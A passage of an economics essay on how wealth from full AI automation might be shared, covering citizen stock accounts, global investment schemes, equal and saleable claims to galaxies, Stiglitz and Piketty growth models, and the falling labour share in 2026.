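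Other proposals would extend the accounts to adults. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, suggests giving adults technology stocks, and The News International's *New plan would let Americans share in AI gains through stock accounts* (2026) puts the amount at $1,000 to $5,000 per adult. Anthropic's framework includes accounts that hold shares in AI companies and that workers could draw on while changing careers. None of these sums would replace a wage, since a person would need $240,000 to earn even $12,000 a year at a 5 per cent return.

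Grants of that size would require heavy taxes. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Ye (2024) modelled a programme that boosted working-class savings. In the model, the programme helped low-skilled adults now in mid-career but reduced growth and welfare in the long run, because the taxes discouraged productive activity. The result depends on the tax, since a levy on land would do less damage than one on new investment.

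Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to hand out capital rather than pay cash and let people buy their own. People who are used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone, including those who would rather spend the money, from a few owners with fleets of autonomous drones. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. The second reason is the strongest, because financial education would not solve that problem. People who sold their shares would make their neighbours less safe as well as themselves, which is an argument for restricting sales. Several post-communist countries let people sell the shares they were given.

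Shares also give their owners less control than they seem to. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that in Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, ordinary shares carry 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, while a single special share that the founders hold through a company carries 50.1 per cent. A separate trust appoints most of the board. Even if the public owned every ordinary share, it could not outvote the founders or make the board pay a dividend.

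### Machines their owners can switch off

Trammell and Ho describe an extreme form of control, in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment fitted with a device that let its owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then stop production much as striking workers do, so anyone who wanted the machines to keep running would have to keep paying the owners, even if no court or legislature took their side.

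Trammell and Ho concede that this may sound cartoonish and that such devices could be extremely dangerous in critical infrastructure. One angry owner could cut off a hospital's electricity, and a hacker could cut off a country's. Requiring many owners to act together would reduce both risks. Bostrom mentions a similar arrangement for governments, in which a set number of key holders could jointly disable important AI hardware remotely. Requiring more people to act together makes sabotage harder, but it also makes it harder for the owners to organise a strike.

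### Who gets left out

Nearly all of these schemes would pay only Americans, who make up 4.2 per cent of humanity, though customers everywhere would contribute to the profits. The Windfall Clause could pay people in any country. AI 2040's planners offer other countries a share of AI wealth in return for following the rules, but *Introducing Plan A* calls this a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system and for planning it before the wealth arrives.

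Bostrom proposes open global investment. One or more AI companies, probably American, would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would promise not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. Foreign investors, including those in rival countries, would have a reason to want the project to succeed. The money would go to shareholders, so people without savings would get none of it unless a government, charity or pension fund bought shares for them.

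Bostrom argues that this would still be more equal than a nationalised American project. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the worldwide Gini coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92. That estimate looks too low. When a fraction p of humanity takes part and the coefficient among them is G, the coefficient for everyone is

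1 − p(1 − G).

The American project would cover 4.2% of the world's people (p = 0.042) and give them equal shares (G = 0), which results in a worldwide coefficient of 0.958. On Trammell and Patel's figures, the coefficient for share ownership within the United States is at least 0.90. Even with G at 0.90, open investment beats the American project only if p is above 0.42, meaning that more than four in ten people in the world would have to live in places where shareholding is as common as it is in America. Far fewer do today. Bostrom is more convincing when he says that many governments would tax their residents' dividends and spread the proceeds, and that companies could open their share registers without waiting for a treaty.

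Sharing a fund equally among everyone in the world instead of only Americans would divide each person's payment by about 23.5. On the figures in Sanders's bill, each American would receive $12,000 a year once AI companies were worth about $163 trillion, 12 times their current value. For everyone in the world to receive that amount, the companies would have to be worth about $3,840 trillion, which would take between four and five more doublings. If AI capital doubled every year, sharing with the rest of the world would delay the $12,000 payment to Americans by less than five years. If it grew by 3 per cent a year, the delay would be 107 years.

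## What happens when equal shares can be sold

Equal claims to galaxies, like equal grants of company shares, stay equal only until people start to sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* traces the scenario's permanent underclass to one rule that lets people trade their claims for assets on Earth. The rich can then use their existing wealth to buy galaxies. How much harm this does depends mainly on the price at which the claims sell.

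### A fair sale and a cheap one

Suppose Dana has $1,000 in savings and a claim to 2.5 galaxies, and galaxies sell for $250 each. She sells her claim to a billionaire for $625. Her total wealth is $1,625 before and after the sale, but now it is all in cash. The billionaire's total wealth is also unchanged, with $625 less in cash and $625 more in galaxies. If everyone sold to a few billionaires in this way, the Gini coefficient for galaxies would rise from 0 to almost 1, while the coefficient for total wealth would not change that day.

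If the price of a galaxy later rises to $25,000, Dana's old claim, which she sold for $625, will be worth $62,500. Leaving aside any interest on her cash, the sale will have moved $61,875 from her to the billionaire. If the same billionaire had bought 400 million galaxies at $250 each from 160 million people like Dana, the galaxies would have cost $100 billion and would then be worth $10 trillion.

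Critics of free sale often treat these two effects as one. Someone who cares only about how wealth is distributed need only worry about underpriced sales. Someone who cares about who controls the galaxies, or about how many years of life their energy could support, has reason to worry about fair sales too. Dana could buy her galaxies back right after a fair sale, but not once she has spent the money on rent.

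### What an equal grant does to inequality

An equal grant adds the same amount to everyone's wealth. The gaps between people, which the Gini coefficient compares with the average holding, stay as they were, and only the average rises. If W is the total wealth that people already have and E is the total value of the grant, the average rises by a factor of (W + E) ÷ W. Therefore

new Gini = old Gini × W ÷ (W + E).

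A grant halves the coefficient if it is worth as much as everything people already own. The formula assumes that the grant is new wealth, as unclaimed galaxies would be. A government could get the same result by taxing existing wealth at a flat rate t and sharing the proceeds equally, which multiplies the coefficient by 1 − t. A grant worth E lowers the coefficient as much as a one-time tax at the rate E ÷ (W + E).

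The World Inequality Lab's wealth shares imply an old coefficient of at least 0.76 for the world. The world's assets were worth about $500 trillion in early 2026. The only other figure needed to calculate the new coefficient is the price of the galaxies.

### What a galaxy might cost

An informal estimate from early 2026 puts the price of an average galaxy between $250 and $25,000, measured as money invested in the stock market today. If share prices rose a hundredfold before the sale, a galaxy would cost between $25,000 and $2.5 million, but other wealth would have grown too, so the ratio of E to W would be about the same.

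| | $250 a galaxy | $2,500 a galaxy | $25,000 a galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each person's 2.5 galaxies | $625 | $6,250 | $62,500 |
| Total value of the grant | $5 trillion | $50 trillion | $500 trillion |
| World Gini coefficient for wealth, starting from 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Galaxies that $100 billion buys | 400 million | 40 million | 4 million |
| As a share of all reachable galaxies | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

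At the highest galaxy price, the grant halves the coefficient. At the lowest, it reduces the coefficient no more than a single 1 per cent wealth tax would, and one large fortune could buy a fiftieth of the reachable universe. Low galaxy prices are bad for equality because the grant adds little to poor people's wealth and the rich can buy so many galaxies.

The top of the range assumes that all 20 billion galaxies together are worth as much as everything people own now. Counting only the roughly $260 trillion that people could readily invest gives $13,000 a galaxy. The bottom of the range assumes that the galaxies together sell for 1 per cent of the world's assets, because if they sold for less, whoever held power a thousand years later might call the auction manifestly unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

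Neither limit is firm. Galaxies contain far more energy than the Earth receives, so they could be worth more than everything on it. At $250,000 per galaxy, the equal grant would cut the coefficient to 0.07. The argument for the lower limit is weaker still, because buyers who expect a future government to cancel the sale will offer less, which could hold the price below $250.

Buyers would also value galaxies differently. Some would value one 10 billion light years away almost as much as one 5 million light years away. Others would pay more for the nearer one, and people who want a traditional life on Earth might pay next to nothing for either. Buyers who want to exchange messages with their galaxies would compete for the few that are close enough, raising the price of those and lowering the price of the rest. Some altruists might not bid at all. A millionth of everything, or 20,000 galaxies,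 would cost an estimated $5 million to $500 million, and one altruistic reader of that estimate thought other donations could do a hundred times as much good.

Other readers doubted that today's wealth would buy anything in such a market. Over very long periods, new share issues could dilute any stake in a present-day company, and owners who do not watch their money tend to lose it to the people who manage it. A more basic objection is that capital earns a return because production needs it, so a machine that could build almost anything from raw matter would make existing factories and savings much less valuable. The reply was that whoever held the most mass and energy would still have military power, even if factories lost their value. If present fortunes lose their value, W shrinks and an equal grant of galaxies reduces inequality by more than the table indicates.

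The estimate also assumes that ordinary people can invest in assets that grow as fast as the average. Suppose shares rise a hundredfold while savings accounts grow tenfold. Someone who keeps their money in the bank would then have to set aside $2,500 today to afford the same galaxy as someone who puts $250 into shares.

### How far the selling could go

Whether there would be enough money to buy out most people depends on the price of a claim. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the scenario, doubted that there would be enough on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, since giving everyone a claim would flood the market with new capital. This is right near the top of the price range, where half of all claims would cost $250 trillion, nearly everything that people could readily invest. It is wrong near the bottom, where all 20 billion galaxies would cost $5 trillion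 and the 60,000 or so richest people could pay that with less than a fifth of their wealth. They would push the price up by bidding against each other, but only to what they were willing to pay for the galaxies.

In a less extreme outcome, everyone ends up holding galaxies and other assets in the same proportions. Each person's share of the galaxies then equals their share of total wealth, including the grant. Someone who owned nothing before the grant would keep 2.5 × E ÷ (W + E) galaxies, which is 1.25 at the highest price and 0.025 at the lowest.

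The second figure is close to what such a person would get without an equal grant. *If the stars were given out today* divides the reachable stars in proportion to present wealth, at about 4.4 million stars per dollar. On average, people with less than $10,000 would each receive about 3 per cent of a Milky Way, people with more than $1 million about 79 Milky Ways, and people with more than $50 billion about 5 million Milky Ways. So if galaxies are cheap and people trade freely, an equal division could end up much like a division by wealth.

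Scott Alexander is less worried about this. In *Open Thread 415* he points out that if the economy grew a hundredfold, anyone with $25,000 in shares now would have $2.5 million, and that people could stay as well off as they are today with very little capital. He doubts that having an eight-figure fortune before the change, rather than a six-figure one, would bring much more than pride. At $250 a galaxy, $100,000 buys 400 galaxies and $10 million buys 40,000. Alexander is right if the extra galaxies provide only a larger house, but if they provide a longer life, the richer buyer gains much more than pride.

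### Why people would sell

Some people would sell because they needed cash. At the lowest price, a whole claim brings in only $625, but that is enough to tempt someone who cannot pay a medical bill. The number of sellers would depend heavily on when the claims were issued. In AI 2040, the citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million a year, and hardly anyone with that income would sell 2.5 galaxies for $625. Many people might sell at that price if governments issued the claims years before such a dividend.

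Impatience would lead others to sell. At a constant annual discount rate r, a benefit that arrives after t years keeps a fraction e^(−rt) of its value. Suppose a benefit arrives when the first ship reaches Andromeda, after 2.5 million years at close to light speed. To a person who discounts by one part in a million each year, it has about 8 per cent of its full value. At one part in 100,000, it has less than a billionth. Both rates are thousands of times lower than the 4 or 5 per cent that ordinary investors expect to earn. Anyone with normal human impatience would therefore value a distant galaxy only for what somebody else might pay for it, and would sell unless they expected its price to rise faster than other investments.

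Many people would also have no idea what their shares were worth. Even people who have thought about the price of a galaxy give low and high estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and a buyer with a better AI adviser could exploit that uncertainty. The critic of AI 2040 compares the plan to the privatisation vouchers that ordinary Russians received after the fall of the Soviet Union and mostly sold cheaply. Giving everyone an equally good adviser would help if people consulted it before selling.

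Finally, a person who stays on Earth can never receive anything from a galaxy beyond the halfway distance, so they might accept any price for their claim to one. But some people would keep even useless claims. The commenter who doubted there was enough money to buy everyone out thought some owners would hold on to their galaxies in the hope that new life forms there would worship them.

An impatient person who sells their share at a fair price gets something they prefer, and no one seems to have wronged them. A person who sells because they underestimated the share's value loses wealth. Someone with an urgent bill may know the value and still have to take the first offer.

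### What trade would gain

Suppose someone who will never leave Earth would sell a galaxy for as little as $100, and a buyer who wants to found a society there would pay up to $10,000. A sale at any price in between would make both better off, and a ban on sales would prevent their combined gain of $9,900.

The price determines how they split the gain. At $250, the seller gains $150 and the buyer gains $9,750, over 98 per cent of the total. Rival buyers would bid the price up towards $10,000, but a single buyer, or a few who had agreed not to compete, could keep it close to $100. A trade can therefore benefit everyone who takes part and still make the rich much richer relative to the poor.

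How much people need to trade depends on how they received their shares. If each person got an eight-billionth of every galaxy, people could get the galaxies they preferred only by trading. After an auction with equal budgets, they would already hold what they had chosen, but they would still have reason to trade as their tastes changed over the centuries and they learned more about what they had bought.

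Some valuable things are hard to provide through trade between two people. Suppose each of 1,000 owners would pay one cent to have a dollar spent on preventing suffering in distant galaxies. Together they value that spending at $10. But an owner who spends the dollar alone gets only one cent of value from it, so each waits for the others to pay and nobody does. They would all be better off if they could agree to a tax that funds it.

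Selling the galaxies would not solve this problem. If one owner buys out the other 999, that owner still values a dollar of such spending at one cent, and the people who care as much as the buyer have far less to contribute in the long run. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* therefore recommends spreading power widely, so that more people can gain by paying together for what they all value. It also warns against futures with millions of independent owners or governments and no way to make anyone contribute.

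### Whether first holdings would stop mattering

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib make the most ambitious defence of selling. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions for the far future, including the settlement of space. They object to common ownership because people who share a resource tend to overuse it and have little reason to improve it. They also oppose splitting resources equally among all persons, because anyone who wanted to use a resource would have to negotiate with a great many owners, and the last to agree could demand an enormous payment. They prefer clear, individual, medium-sized holdings, even if the first owners got them just by arriving first.

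The objection about many owners is very strong against giving each person a slice of every galaxy, because a settler who wanted to use one would need eight billion signatures. It is much weaker against giving each person 2.5 whole galaxies, which is plenty to use without anyone else's permission. Goldstein and Salib themselves expect AI to make bargaining far easier by checking quality, detecting fraud and monitoring contracts. If they are right, divided ownership will cause fewer problems too.

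They also appeal to the Coase theorem, under which people will trade until every resource is in its most efficient use, whoever owned it at the beginning, as long as bargaining costs nothing. A mine ends up with the best operator whether a duke or a miner owned it first. But the first owner gets the money from the sale, so who owned it first matters a great deal to the miner. On this reasoning, letting people sell equal shares would make resource use as efficient as it would be under first come, first served, with wealth spread far more equally.

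Goldstein and Salib go further and argue that first holdings need not determine later ones. They are responding to warnings, such as Forethought's, that whoever first seizes the solar system's resources could stay ahead permanently. They point to American industry, where John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world market today. Hoarding a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, others can find better ways to use it, and a democracy can break up a company that grows too powerful.

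The example is about companies, and a company can lose its dominance while its owners stay rich. When American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, its shareholders received shares in the companies that replaced it. Trade itself doesn't make wealth more equal either, because a person who trades at market prices gives up as much value as they get. Early advantages can fade only if people who start with little have some other way to gain wealth, such as wages, inventions or transfers from the state.

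Full automation takes away wages. It also makes it harder to get rich by inventing something, because AI would do the research, and someone with 1,000 galaxies could run about 1,000 times as much research as someone with one. Substitutes don't help if the scarce resource is usable energy itself. The critic of AI 2040 thinks a superintelligence might find a loophole in the second law of thermodynamics, which makes usable energy run down, but would not count on it.

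Suppose one person owns 90 galaxies and another owns 10. Neither earns wages, and each wants as many galaxies as possible but doesn't care how soon they get them. Any swap that gives one person more galaxies leaves the other with fewer, so they never trade and the split is permanent. Goldstein and Salib reply that the two can still enlarge the total. One could specialise in engines and the other in computing, and together they would reach more galaxies before the expansion of space carried them out of range.

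This reply is correct, and the gain could be very large. Leaving a thousand years earlier would save only about one part in 5 million of the endowment. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, better engines that raised the speed of probes from 80 to 99 per cent of light speed would put more than five times as many galaxies within reach.

Cooperation can increase total wealth without making its distribution more equal. If it raised the two owners' total from 100 galaxies to 500 and each holding grew in proportion, they would have 450 and 50, still nine to one. If they split the gain evenly, they would have 290 and 210, and the smaller owner's share would rise from 10 to 42 per cent. But the larger owner would agree to an even split only if it could not get what the smaller owner offered on better terms elsewhere. With nine times the resources and AI that can do any kind of research, the larger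 owner might not need a partner.

The remaining option is taxation. *Dos Capital*, a commentary on Trammell and Patel's essay, says the best investors would end up owning galaxies if machines replace all labour, people keep control of their capital and invest it sensibly, property stays secure, and governments do not redistribute much. Goldstein and Salib reject the last condition. They expect voters who have lost their wages to demand redistribution, and they argue that a majority could easily tax, or even expropriate, a small group that owned all the AI. Astral Codex Ten leans towards expecting less redistribution than today once governments no longer need workers, though established democracies might continue redistributing for a while.

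If the voters do get their way, redistribution, rather than the market alone, will have limited the inequality. Buyers who expected a heavy tax on large holdings would also offer less for each galaxy in the first sales, so the people who sold early would bear part of the cost of a tax meant to help them.

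## How wages have limited inequality, and what full automation changes

People who own nothing, including those who have sold all their shares, can live on wages, save part of them and buy shares. Wages have also tended to rise as the rich accumulated capital, which has helped keep the gap between large fortunes and everyone else's wealth from growing indefinitely. Full automation could end both effects, and the argument that equal shares would not last depends largely on this.

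### How one person's saving raises another's pay

Trammell and Patel explain the effect with hammers, which lose value when there are more of them than hands to use them. It works in four steps:

1. Owners reinvest their income, so each worker has more equipment to work with.
2. Each extra machine adds less to output than the last, because the same number of people have to run them all. The return on capital falls.
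3. Employers compete for people to run the extra machines, so wages rise.
4. People without wealth can save more, while large fortunes grow more slowly.

Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Distribution of Income and Wealth Among Individuals* (1969) that wages can eventually make everybody's wealth equal. In the simplest version of his model, everyone earns the same wage w and the same return r on capital, and saves the same fraction s of their income. All families have the same number of children, so they grow at the same rate n, and they divide their estates equally. Doubling both workers and capital doubles output.

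If a family owns kᵢ of capital per member, that amount changes each year by

s(w + rkᵢ) − nkᵢ.

The same formula gives the change in k, the average holding across all families. Let x be the family's holding as a fraction of the average, kᵢ ÷ k. Putting the two together, x changes each year by

(sw ÷ k) × (1 − x).

A family with less than the average (x below 1) therefore catches up, and a family with more falls back towards the average. The return r and the growth rate n drop out because they change every fortune by the same percentage, whereas saving from wages adds a larger percentage to a small fortune than to a large one. Suppose one woman owns $1 million and another owns $10,000. Both earn a wage of $50,000 and a 5 per cent return, and both save a tenth of their income. The richer woman saves $10,000, which adds 1 per cent to her fortune. The poorer one saves $5,050, which adds more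 than 50 per cent to hers.

The gaps close faster when workers receive a larger share of income. If people save 10 per cent of their income, workers receive 70 per cent of all income and capital is worth five years' income, the gaps shrink by 1.4 per cent a year and halve in about 50 years. If workers received only 35 per cent, halving the gaps would take a century.

Wealth has not evened out like this in practice, because people differ in pay, saving and luck. Stiglitz himself showed that inequality can persist if each family leaves everything to one child. But the force that pulls fortunes together in the model is real, and it comes entirely from wages.

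### When more capital means a larger share for owners

When capital grows, owners have more machines, but each machine earns less. Whether the owners' share of income rises depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) defines σ as the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour, divided by the percentage change in the ratio of wages to the price of using capital. When σ is low, firms have to use capital and labour in roughly fixed proportions whatever each costs, as Albrecht explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*.

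The usual formula for output Y assumes that σ stays constant:

Y = A[αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. If competition pays owners what the last unit of capital adds to output, the capital share is

αK^ρ ÷ [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ].

As capital accumulates, the capital share falls if σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative. It stays at α if σ is exactly 1 and rises towards 100 per cent if σ is above 1.

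Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers get 70 and owners get 30. Capital then grows tenfold while the workforce and the technology stay the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Return per unit of capital | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 70 | 30 | | 30% |
| 0.5 | 137 | 131 | 6 | Down 98% | 4% |
| 1 | 200 | 140 | 60 | Down 80% | 30% |
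| 2 | 272 | 115 | 156 | Down 48% | 58% |
| Perfect substitutes | 370 | 70 | 300 | Unchanged | 81% |

When σ is 0.5, owners have ten times as much capital but only a fifth of their old income. Each owner still gains by saving, but their combined saving makes capital so plentiful that they all lose income. When σ is 2, wages rise by 65 per cent, but workers still end up with a much smaller share. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, extra machines do not change wages, and another tenfold increase in capital would raise the owners' share to 98 per cent.

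### Piketty and his critics

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth becomes more and more concentrated unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. In his account, the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, and capital owners' share of income rises as they accumulate more capital.

The capital share of national income equals r × β, where r is the rate of return on capital and β is the value of all capital measured in years of national income. In the long run β equals s ÷ g, the saving rate divided by the economy's growth rate. A country that saves 12 per cent of its income and grows by 2 per cent a year ends up with capital worth six years' income, and at a 5 per cent return the owners of that capital receive 30 per cent of national income. If growth slows to 1 per cent, capital rises to twelve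 years' income.

The owners' share would then double if the return stayed at 5 per cent. But the return falls as capital becomes plentiful, so the share rises only if the return falls by less than half. That requires σ to be above 1. Piketty put it between 1.3 and 1.6. The share would rise from 30 to 38 per cent if σ were 1.5, but would fall to 15 per cent if σ were 0.5.

Most measurements put σ below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found a long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy. Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from many countries, with an average of 0.9. They found that researchers tended to publish large, statistically significant estimates and leave out small ones, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Also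 favouring data on single industries and methods that use information about the return on capital lowered it to 0.3. That is probably too low for a whole economy, which can also replace labour by shifting from industries that use many workers to industries that use few. Even the uncorrected average is below what Piketty's argument requires.

Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, adds that most of these estimates overstate the support for Piketty's theory because they ignore depreciation. Suppose a machine earns $100 a year and loses $60 of its value, leaving its owner $40. If more machines push the earnings down to $80, gross income falls by a fifth, but the owner's net income halves to $20. The elasticity measured after depreciation is therefore always lower than the one measured before depreciation, and Piketty's argument is about income after depreciation.

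Rognlie also found that the increase in capital's share came from housing. In seven large rich economies between 1948 and 2010, housing's part of net income rose from about 3 to 9 per cent, while other private capital's part fell from 23 to 20 per cent. Land had become scarcer and building more expensive, so owners gained from a shortage of capital, whereas Piketty's theory is about an abundance of it. Piketty has since accepted that large swings in property prices matter, and he was never committed to the standard model. "I do not believe in the basic neoclassical model," he says in a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, adding that things would be almost as bad even if the model were true.

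Trammell and Patel give further reasons to think that Piketty was wrong about the past. If σ had been well above 1, it would be a coincidence that the capital share stayed roughly constant for so long. Inventors would also have focused on making machines more efficient. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, a 1 per cent improvement in the robots' efficiency is worth ten times as much as the same improvement in the workers', yet most inventions have saved labour. And if machines could already expand production without more workers, each new technology would have raised the growth rate permanently, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace.

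The best evidence on Piketty's side, cited in Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution*, comes from the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found an elasticity above 1 when new technology made capital cheaper. In that case, the elasticity is above 1 after depreciation too. Rognlie considers this version of the argument more plausible than Piketty's but still unlikely, because it implies that the value of equipment should have risen relative to income, which did not happen. Cheap computers are closer to what AI would provide than the buildings and tractors behind many of the older estimates, so this disagreement matters more for the future than for judging Piketty's account of the past.

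### When machines no longer need hands

Trammell and Patel mainly argue that full automation would make Piketty right about inequality after all. A person with two hands has little use for a third hammer, but a robot can be built to hold it. Owners could then add robots and tools together, so a shortage of workers would no longer push down the return on capital. Employers would have no reason to pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

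The low elasticities measured in the past do not count against this, because they describe how well firms could replace workers with the machines of their time. A machine that can do every job is a different kind of capital. It remains uncertain whether such machines will exist and how much of the economy they will cover.

Without wages, the ratio between two fortunes in Stiglitz's model never changes. The woman with $1 million now receives $50,000 a year and saves $5,000, while the woman with $10,000 receives $500 and saves $50. Both fortunes grow by half a per cent, so one stays a hundred times as large as the other. Trammell and Patel similarly expect income inequality to settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. Differences in saving or returns would drive it higher.

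In the same equation, if everyone starts with the same amount and behaves in the same way, x stays at 1 for everybody. So full automation doesn't by itself create inequality from an equal start, but it removes the force that would correct any inequality that arises in another way. Someone like Dana, who sold her galaxies and spent the money, could never earn them back.

Wages can also become less effective at limiting inequality well before machines do everything. In many standard models, people will supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed return, so the long-run gains from automation go to workers. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) assumes instead that people hold more capital only if the return is higher. Automation makes firms want more capital, which raises the return and makes existing fortunes grow faster. Because owners take more of the gain, less is left for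 wages, and incomes at the bottom can stagnate. The paper finds that the returns relevant to its theory have increased over time, and that automation explains part of the rise in inequality.

### Poor countries would lose their way of catching up

The same force has also limited inequality between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment and know-how and had plenty of workers to use them.

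Suppose a poor country has a tenth as much capital per worker as a rich one but the same technology. If σ is 1 and the capital share is 30 per cent, the poor country produces half as much per worker, and a machine there earns five times as much as in the rich country, which gives investors a strong reason to build there. (Actual returns differ much less, since poor countries often also lack the technology and institutions.) Under full automation, a machine would earn the same in both countries. The poor country would produce a tenth as much per person, and investors would have no incentive to move capital there.

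Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from joining the world economy. AI tends to save labour and natural resources, so it could reduce demand for what those countries sell. It also tends to produce a few dominant winners, mostly in rich countries.

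Some poor countries could live off their natural resources, as Gulf states now use their oil to attract data centres. But Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive only around 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa. Schemes that share AI wealth only among Americans would therefore do lasting harm beyond the missed payments, because the people left out would have no other way to catch up.

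### If some human work stays scarce

All of this assumes that machines can replace people almost everywhere. If a few essential jobs still need a person, more machines make the people who do those jobs more valuable, and the economy still fits the part of the table where σ is below 1. Trammell and Patel accept this, and write that demand for labour would then soar and workers' share of income could even rise.

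Such jobs might survive because customers want a person, even though a machine could do the work. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters, decades after computers began to beat them. But such jobs would protect wages in general only if people kept spending a substantial part of their income on human work as machine-made alternatives became cheap and plentiful.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to Trammell and Patel's essay, observes that in every standard model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero once automation is advanced enough. The reasoning is that machines that can do everything and outnumber people will together earn more than people do, just as everyone outside Italy, put together, earns more than the Italians. Labour could avoid this only if human work were a luxury, which in economics means something people spend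 a larger fraction of their income on as they get richer.

Suppose people spent a fifth of all income on human carers, teachers and musicians. With the same saving rate and amount of capital as before, gaps in wealth would halve in about 170 years, compared with 50 when workers receive 70 per cent of income. This assumes the money is spread widely among these workers. If most of it went to a few stars, as it did to Nozick's basketball player, wages would become another source of inequality.

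A more limited reply is that workers can get richer even as their share of income shrinks. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share whenever σ is above 1, but lowers wages only when σ is above a higher threshold. In the paper's main example, labour's share falls and wages rise, as in the table when σ is 2.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a fall in labour's share of income can itself raise wages. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so workers gain if automation raises output by more than it cuts their share. Autor and Kausik estimate that in all twelve rich countries they studied, labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages, and that its decline produced about 16 per cent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

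Those estimates are fragile because they depend on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars, and measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars can reverse the result. The broader point still holds, but Autor and Kausik acknowledge its limits. A fall in labour's share caused by companies' market power would lower wages directly. Their formula also gives a wage of zero when labour's share reaches zero, so it provides no reason to expect wages to continue under full automation. Inequality can also grow while wages rise, if owners' income rises faster.

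### The labour share in 2026

In the United States, labour's share of output is lower than at any time since the official series began in 1947. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in non-farm businesses received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026. That leaves 47 per cent for owners, compared with the 44 per cent Trammell and Patel reported a year earlier. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent over the year, while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent.

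A broader measure shows the same decline. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of all American income in that quarter, from a peak of about 58 per cent in 1970. Corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 per cent, up from an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic.

Rognlie's explanation for the earlier rise in capital's share does not fit this rise well. The business figures exclude owner-occupied housing, so home values cannot explain the fall in labour's share. Faster depreciation could explain some of it, because computers wear out or become obsolete quickly and labour's share is measured against output before depreciation is subtracted. But the national accounts measure profits after depreciation, and those profits are also at a record high.

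Labour's share of income was fairly steady at 60 to 65 per cent in the decades after the Second World War. It began to fall in 2001, long before the current AI boom, so AI is not yet the main cause. Economists have blamed computers, imports, weaker unions and the rise of a few very profitable companies. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far (Asianet Newsable, *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*). But he saw signs that it was replacing young and inexperienced workers in some sectors, and warned that its returns might go mainly to capital.

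AI could also hold down wages without replacing anyone. Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in houses and factories. A data centre uses an enormous amount of capital and employs very few people, so the same money creates less demand for labour than it would elsewhere. Owners are still saving, but few of the new tools reach workers. This effect would fade if the data-centre boom ended, unlike the effect of machines that could do everyone's job.

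If machines were already replacing people on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent gains began before AI could have caused them, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

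## Saving, patience and inheritance

Without wages, equal shares of wealth stay equal only if everyone uses them the same way. Some people would spend much of what their machines earned and others would reinvest nearly all of it, so the gap between their fortunes would grow each year.

### How small differences compound

Suppose that everyone starts with the same capital, nobody earns a wage, and all capital earns the same return r. If a person reinvests a fraction s of their income, their wealth grows by r × s a year. After t years, the wealth of someone who reinvests s₁, divided by the wealth of someone who reinvests s₂, is

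[(1 + rs₁) ÷ (1 + rs₂)]^t.

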